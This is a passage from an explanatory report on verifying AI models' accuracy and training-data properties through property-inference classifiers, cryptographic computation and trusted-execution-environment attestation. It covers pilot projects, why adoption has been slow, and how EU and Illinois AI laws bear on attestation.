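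But the classifier makes many mistakes. Duddu and colleagues found that it often could not recognise an exact share, so they widened most of the targets. For example, a model also meets a requirement of 40 percent women if its training data had 30 or 50 percent. They then set the classifier to reject only 5 percent of the models that met the requirement, and measured how many of the models that didn't meet it were still accepted.

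| Data and property | False accepts for an easy target | False accepts for the hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| Census, share of women | 0% (target 0% women) | 78% (target 50 to 70%) |
| Census, share of white people | 0% (target 0% white) | 85% (target 40 to 60%) |
| Hand X-rays, share of females | 0% (target 20 to 40%) | 35% (target 40 to 60%) |
| Citation network, average number of links | 0% (target 9 to 11) | 32% (target 11 to 13) |

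The lender claims that its training data is 41 percent women. For the closest census target, 30 to 50 percent, the classifier accepted 70 percent of the models it should have rejected, so such a test is of little use to the regulator. It works best at extremes, such as detecting that the training data contained no women.

A dishonest lender can make the result even less reliable by slightly changing the model's first layer and then retraining the other layers to restore accuracy. In the citation test, the classifier accepted every model altered this way. Duddu and colleagues then trained the classifier on altered models as well, which reduced false accepts of such models to zero for the citation network and to at most 25 percent for the X-rays.

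The paper concludes that the defence makes the classifier robust, but its results for the census data don't support this. The classifier still wrongly accepted up to 35 percent of altered models, and up to 29 percent when the target was 30 to 50 percent women. In one case, the defence raised the false accept rate from 10 to 19 percent.

### Combining inference with cryptography

The hybrid method in the 2023 paper starts with the classifier, which takes little compute, and uses two-party computation only for some provers. The regulator can choose between two versions, depending on which mistake it considers worse.

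**Appeals.** The regulator sets the classifier to accept only 5 percent of the lenders that fail the requirement. This makes it reject many honest lenders as well, and they can appeal and have the two servers repeat the check. If $P$ is the share of lenders that appeal, the expected cost per lender is

$$\omega_{\text{inf}} + P\,\omega_{\text{crypt}} \approx P\,\omega_{\text{crypt}}$$

where $\omega_{\text{inf}}$ is the cost of inference and $\omega_{\text{crypt}}$ the much higher cost of two-party computation. If 30 percent of the provers are rejected and appeal, the X-ray model needs on average $0.3 \times 1{,}367 \approx 410$ seconds and 69 GB per prover, instead of 1,367 seconds and 229 GB.

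How much time the hybrid saves depends heavily on the requirement. With the classifier that Duddu and colleagues trained to resist tampering, only 1 percent of honest provers would have to appeal if the X-ray data must be 20 to 40 percent female, so the average time is 14 seconds. If the range is 50 to 70 percent, 74 percent would have to appeal, and the average rises to about 1,012 seconds. If census data must be 30 to 50 percent women, 89 percent would have to appeal, so the hybrid saves almost no time in the case most like the lender's.

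Appeals correct wrongful rejections, but a wrongly accepted lender has no reason to appeal, so the 5 percent rate of wrongful acceptances remains.

**Spot checks.** The regulator instead sets the classifier to reject only 5 percent of honest lenders, who then have no right of appeal. It accepts many lenders that should fail, so it picks some of the accepted ones at random for two-party computation. If it accepted $N_a$ lenders, $z$ of them wrongly, and checks $s$, the probability of catching exactly $t$ is

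$$P(T = t) = \frac{\binom{z}{t}\binom{N_a - z}{s - t}}{\binom{N_a}{s}}$$

If the regulator accepts 12 of 20 lenders, 3 of them wrongly, and checks 6 of those 12, it has a 91 percent chance of catching at least one of the three and a 9 percent chance of catching all three. Checking all 12 would catch all three. Six checks among 20 lenders again take an average of 410 seconds per lender, based on the time for the X-ray model.

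Spot checks may also discourage cheating, since each accepted lender in this example has a 50 percent chance of being checked, and the check makes no mistakes. This effect depends on the penalty, and the regulator can't rely on it for lenders that don't know they fail the requirement.

### Choosing a method

The parties can use different methods. If a data vendor has no TEE but the lender does, the vendor could prove the share of women in its dataset with a zero-knowledge proof, and the lender could attest to the training with a quote. Duddu and colleagues say that Laminator can incorporate such assurances. The regulator still has to confirm that the proof and the quote refer to the same dataset. If the vendor's commitment is not the hash in the quote, this requires a further proof that both were computed from the same data.

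A TEE is usually the best choice when one is available, even if the prover has to rent it. The table includes the main alternatives for provers that can't use one.

| Property | Model size | Verifiers | Hardware available to the prover | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up of a dataset | No model involved | Any number | Rented or shared TEE | Quote from a certified measurer |
| Make-up of a dataset | No model involved | One or a few | Ordinary computers | Two-party count on independent servers |
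| Make-up of a dataset | No model involved | Many | Ordinary computers | Zero-knowledge proof of the count |
| Accuracy, if the model may be disclosed | Any size the certifier can run | Any number | None | Certifier's signature |
| Accuracy of a confidential model | Up to about 13 billion parameters | Many | Ordinary data-centre GPU | Zero-knowledge proof on a small test |
| Make-up of the data behind a model | Small network | One or a few | Ordinary computers | Two-party computation, or the hybrid if the target is easy to recognise |
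| Proof of training | Logistic regression or a small network | Many | Ordinary computers | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Proof of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion parameters | Many | Rented or shared confidential GPU | Quote covering the whole run |
| Proof of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion parameters | Many | Ordinary GPU with 80 GB | Zero-knowledge proof for a short run |
| Proof of training from scratch | Large language model | Any number | Ordinary GPUs | No practical method yet |

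## What has been deployed, and what else slows adoption

Companies already run TEEs in production, but mostly to keep data secret. By late 2026, property attestation for AI models existed as open-source software, research prototypes and a few pilots. Scarce hardware is only part of the reason for this limited adoption, because a lender with a working TEE still needs a certified measurer, a regulator that accepts attestation quotes, and people who know how to check them.

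### TEEs that only keep data secret

The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) gives two well-known examples of TEEs in use. The messaging service Signal uses SGX enclaves so that its own servers cannot see who is contacting whom. Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing AI requests from its devices, in a transparency log. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a UK pilot in which an enclave adds up figures from two sites without either site seeing the other's raw numbers.

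In all these cases, the attestation convinces people that their data are safe. It tells them nothing about a model's accuracy or training data.

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Confidential AI Inferencing service runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine under a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Users can therefore check which model is answering, but this is evidence of accuracy only if someone has also attested to that version's accuracy. The paper proposes a similar arrangement for models that help assess public grant applications, but this is only a design.

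Apart from research systems such as Laminator and PAL\*M, five projects come closer to property attestation:

| Project | What the evidence covers | Who has to be convinced | Hardware | Stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManaTEE, from TikTok | Result of an agreed test on a confidential model | A partner, regulator or customer | Intel TDX or AMD SEV | Open-source software |
| AICert, from Mithril Security | Origin of a fine-tuned model | Anyone who has the training inputs | A cloud company's virtual TPM | Proof of concept |
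| *Attestable Audits*, from the University of Cambridge | Result of a secret test on a confidential model | Regulators and users | AWS Nitro Enclaves | Research prototype |
| Trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, 2024 | The enclave's software | Both the model's owner and the evaluator | AMD SEV-SNP and an H100 | Trial with public stand-ins |
| Pilot by Google DeepMind and two evaluators, 2026 | The enclave's software | Both the model's owner and the evaluator | Intel TDX and an H100 | Pilot with a proprietary model |

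### ManaTEE

TikTok started ManaTEE in 2024 and has since released it through the Linux Foundation's Confidential Computing Consortium. Sun and Choi, in *ManaTEE*, explain how a company can use it to prove a model's test results, which is essentially an accuracy attestation. The company and its customer agree on a test script, such as one from lm-evaluation-harness, a popular collection of language-model tests. ManaTEE runs the script on the model inside the TEE and signs the result together with a fresh random number and hashes of the model and script.

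A customer would have to check that the agreed script specifies the exact test data, for example by including their hash, because the list of signed items does not include the data. The customer should also make sure that the report's "eat_nonce" field contains its own random number. Sun and Choi say that this field holds a hash of the model, which is the same every time and so cannot show that the test is recent. In an Entity Attestation Token, the field normally holds the verifier's challenge, and it can hold several values.

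Sun and Choi's post is good evidence that usable software exists, but they name no outside organisation that has relied on a ManaTEE result and give no evidence that any regulator or customer has accepted an attestation quote.

### AICert

Mithril Security, an AI security company, developed AICert with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, call the joint work a proof of concept. AICert produces a kind of proof of training, but only for fine-tuning.

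AICert uses a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a software version of the security chip from the 2004 proposals. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* gives the steps:

1. **Start.** AICert rents a virtual machine, and the module's registers 0 to 13 record the software that loads.
2. **Inputs.** It adds the hash of the server's certificate to register 15 and the hashes of the training inputs to register 14.
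3. **Training.** It fine-tunes the model with Axolotl, an open-source training program.
4. **Outputs.** It adds the hash of the finished model to register 8.
5. **Quote.** It asks the cloud company for a signed quote with all the register values.

The regulator therefore has to trust the cloud company that signs the quote. A TPM also records only what was loaded and does not isolate the training program from the rest of the machine. Unless training runs in a confidential virtual machine, the host could interfere with it after it starts.

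An AICert certificate identifies the fine-tuning data by their hash, so somebody with access to the data still has to inspect them for copyrighted or biased material. The data behind the original model remain unknown, as with any model trained outside a TEE. Millet's *AICert v1.0* therefore claims too much when it says that providers can use the certificates to prove that they did not train a model on copyrighted or biased data.

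RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, warned that AICert was still under development in August 2025 and should not be used in production. Development may have stalled, since ecosyste.ms' *AICert*, a software listing updated in May 2025, dates the last code change to June 2024.

### A prototype with a signed result

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system closer to what the loan regulator needs. Their enclave runs an audit without revealing the model or the test, and the signed score then goes into a public transparency log. When a customer later queries the model, a second attestation links the answer to the logged score.

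The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues reduced Llama 3.1 to four bits per parameter and ran it on four processor cores. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the same model at higher precision on an ordinary GPU. The four-bit version scored 51.4 percent on MMLU, and the higher-precision version scored 58.9 percent.

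By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, the enclave cost \$5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU \$0.12, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive. Their introduction gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's, but that figure is for an ordinary processor that runs no enclave. They expect a version on confidential GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price, but they did not build one.

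### Two pilots between organisations

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the data-sharing software PySyft, ran a trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's confidential models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test, so the trial involved no real secrets. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and only the researcher who started the test received the result.

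This changed in August 2026, when Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini model without showing Google their questions and without being shown the model. One evaluator was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own prompts about harmful content. The other was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. AVERI used prompts that MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, had never run on any model.

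*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Before either side uploads anything, both check a signed measurement of the enclave's software. Each side then reviews the code the other wants to run. Because code can contain trade secrets, a party may black out parts of its own code if a tool confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

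The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting the model's software to use only open-source functions would have taken Google a large engineering effort, so some of the code stayed proprietary and AVERI could not inspect it. Google's service also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement.

Google therefore owned the model, hosted the machine and took part in the verification. Researchers had already shown in 2025 that physical access can be enough to extract attestation keys, which weakens Trask and colleagues' argument that a cloud company can break an enclave only by colluding with the chip maker. Google had physical access and was also the company under test. An independent host would have given AVERI better protection.

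As far as the paper describes, the pilot also produced no attestation that a customer could check later. AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff evaluated them, so the enclave never computed the score. A customer who wants to rely on the result has to trust AVERI, much as it would trust a certifier. The pilot is a significant step because it shows that two organisations will put real secrets into a shared TEE, but it isn't yet property attestation.

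### Nobody has the job of certifying measurers

Chip makers publish reference values for their own firmware and drivers, but none of these projects uses a recognised certifier of measurers. In ManaTEE, the two parties agree on the script themselves, and in the Google pilot, the parties reviewed each other's code.

This works for two organisations that have weeks to prepare, but it works badly for a market, because each new verifier has to repeat the review or accept the opinion of someone it has no particular reason to trust.

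Reproducible builds are the best partial substitute. They let anyone compile the published source code into exactly the same program and work out its measurement. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person publishing a different measurement is enough to expose a swapped program. In their own pilot, the operating system could not be reproduced this way because its build process requires Google's private signing keys.

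Even a reproducible build only shows which source code is running, so somebody still has to check that code for mistakes. A standards body or an existing testing laboratory could do this, and some groundwork has begun. The US standards institute NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. AVERI is developing auditing standards, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Neither plan amounts to a list of approved measurers.

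### Provers and verifiers wait for each other

A lender gains little from issuing quotes that nobody accepts, and a regulator gains little from learning to check quotes that nobody issues. Suppose that setting up attestation costs a lender $F$, that $m$ verifiers accept its quotes, and that each acceptance is worth $v$. The lender comes out ahead only if

$$m v > F$$

If the set-up costs \$60,000 and each business customer that accepts a quote saves the lender \$5,000 in separate checks, the lender needs at least 13 such customers to save money overall. At the start no customers accept quotes, so the lender has no reason to begin. The customers face the same calculation, with the number of lenders in place of the number of customers.

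There is little direct evidence that adoption is slow because both sides are waiting. ManaTEE and AICert are free, and their developers name no outside verifier that relies on them, which fits that explanation. But RAND's warning alone would be enough to keep a careful company from using AICert.

Incompatible evidence formats make the problem worse by giving verifiers more work. In August 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE announced TRACE, a common format for evidence about which software ran and under which policies (OPAQUE, 2026). AMD and Intel are among its collaborators. OPAQUE sells products in this field, so its press release is weak evidence that others will adopt the format. TRACE could save a regulator from writing a separate program for each maker's evidence, but the regulator would still have to decide which measurers to accept.

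Adoption can start without a broad agreement, because some verifiers already want a TEE to protect their own secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets poorly. AVERI benefited from the enclave in its first test, when no one else was using the system, because its prompts stayed secret. Once an evaluator and a developer have an enclave running, producing a signed result takes little extra work. They would need a program that scores the answers automatically, and then a quote, which takes about a second.

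A single powerful verifier can also break the deadlock. If the loan regulator's approval is worth \$80,000 to each lender, that approval alone justifies spending the \$60,000.

### Auditors need skills and time

The 2024 trial used five rows of public data and took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4 percent of that time. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

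In their paper on the Google pilot, Trask and colleagues cite this earlier trial and say that legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck, more so than the extra computing time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) likewise says routine outside scrutiny will need simpler procedures as well as technical infrastructure that can handle many audits.

Auditors who want to learn the technical side get limited help. Schnabl and colleagues found that many TEE platforms had little documentation and lacked easy-to-use software libraries. Unmitigated Risk claims that the infrastructure for attestation does not work at scale. This is one commentator's judgement, but that commentator otherwise supports the technology.

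Confidential virtual machines have made some of the work easier because they run existing programs with few changes. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls them more promising than hardware approaches that are further from production use or need new chips.

Review time would also fall if verifiers shared the work. If reviewing one measurement script takes 40 hours, reviewing 20 different scripts for 20 lenders takes 800 hours, but reviewing a single certified script for all of them takes only 40. Legal work is harder to share, at least until lenders and regulators have standard contracts.

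Participants in the 2024 trial asked for something like the lock icon that browsers show for a secure website. Users don't need to know the details behind that icon because browser makers have already decided whose certificates to trust. A similar icon for attestation would need somebody to decide which measurers to trust, and no certifier does this yet.

### A state may not trust another state's chip maker

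Every project in the table relies on Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or a cloud company to vouch for the result. A government that suspects one of these companies of secretly helping its home government has little reason to accept the quote. This concern is greatest for agreements between rival states, where the prover may be a foreign government with influence over the chip maker.

The concern is weaker for the loan regulator. Its office computers probably contain a processor from one of the same makers, and a chip company would risk its reputation if it helped a lender misstate the share of women in a dataset. But the regulator would be relying on the maker in a new way, because a flaw in an office computer does not normally produce false evidence that benefits someone else.

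Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit separately on TEEs from several makers. Verifiers can then choose which attestation to trust, or demand that all of them agree. But the model and the test data have to be loaded into every one of these TEEs, and one broken TEE is enough to leak them. Suppose each of three makers' TEEs has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that all three are compromised, so that a cheat could forge a unanimous result, is

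$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

while the chance that at least one can leak the secrets is

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$$

This may not matter to a lender that attests to a dataset on its own machines, since it is not hiding the data from itself, but it should matter a great deal to an evaluator with a secret test. The method is also little help to a state that distrusts the United States, because Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon are all American.

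*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes instead attaching devices to a data centre's network cables. These would record evidence of what ran on the prover's hardware, so the two sides would not need a chip that both trust. The proposal is still at the design stage. It would also require far more access to the prover's premises than a regulator needs to read a quote. That access may be acceptable in an arms-control agreement but would be hard to justify for a loan model.

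### What the law asks for

A legal duty could give provers a reason to start. The duty closest to the lender's case is in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and the duties for such systems take effect on 2 December 2027.

The final wording of Article 10(3) keeps the idea from the 2021 proposal. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* quotes it as requiring training, validation and testing datasets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and to have "the appropriate statistical properties" for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider may meet the requirement with a combination of datasets. *Article 10 data and data governance*, an unofficial copy of the text, also lists duties to examine datasets for possible biases and to identify gaps.

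| Requirement in Article 10 | What an attestation could contribute |
|---|---|
| Appropriate statistical properties for the people concerned | The distribution of sex, age or region in the dataset |
| Properties met by a combination of datasets | Separate attested counts, which the regulator adds up |
| Examination for possible biases | Proof that an agreed bias test ran, and its result |
| Relevant and representative for the intended purpose | Figures to inform the judgement, which people have to make |
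| Identification of gaps in the data | Little, beyond showing which groups have few records |

Article 10 does not require hardware attestation. It also sets no minimum share for any group, so a quote showing 41 percent women cannot settle whether the lender complies. But these provisions do not prevent a lender from including the quote in its evidence. Whether it carries any weight depends on the regulator and on technical standards. Davenport convenes a working group in the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that is writing standards for the Act. If one of those standards listed attestation as acceptable evidence, lenders would know in advance that the expense was worthwhile.

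A regulator may also have an easier way to check a provider's data than through attestation. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets market surveillance authorities inspect a provider's datasets where their work requires it. Attestation would then be most useful to customers, who have no such right, or to a regulator that wants to avoid handling customer records.

Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, creates a different kind of demand. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that frontier developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Fines can reach \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. The audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

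The act is about catastrophic risks, so the auditor will mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the audit provisions as covering access, reporting, record retention and publication, and does not mention hardware attestation. A quote could still support part of an audit, for instance by showing that a developer ran a required safety test on the model it released. This is an inference from the purpose of the audits, and an auditor with full access to the developer's staff and records may not need a quote.

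Confidentiality could be a stronger reason to use TEEs in Illinois, where legislators added protocols for protecting proprietary information, according to the Daily Herald. A double-blind test like the one in the Google pilot would let an auditor test a model without receiving it or revealing the questions. But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the auditing expertise and infrastructure still have to be built before 2028. Auditors who are short of time may well choose methods they already know.

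California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help developers find auditors and the public identify them, but it does not require anyone to use a TEE. It would help attestation more if it also recorded which auditors were competent to check quotes, or if registered auditors began to certify measurers that other auditors could use.
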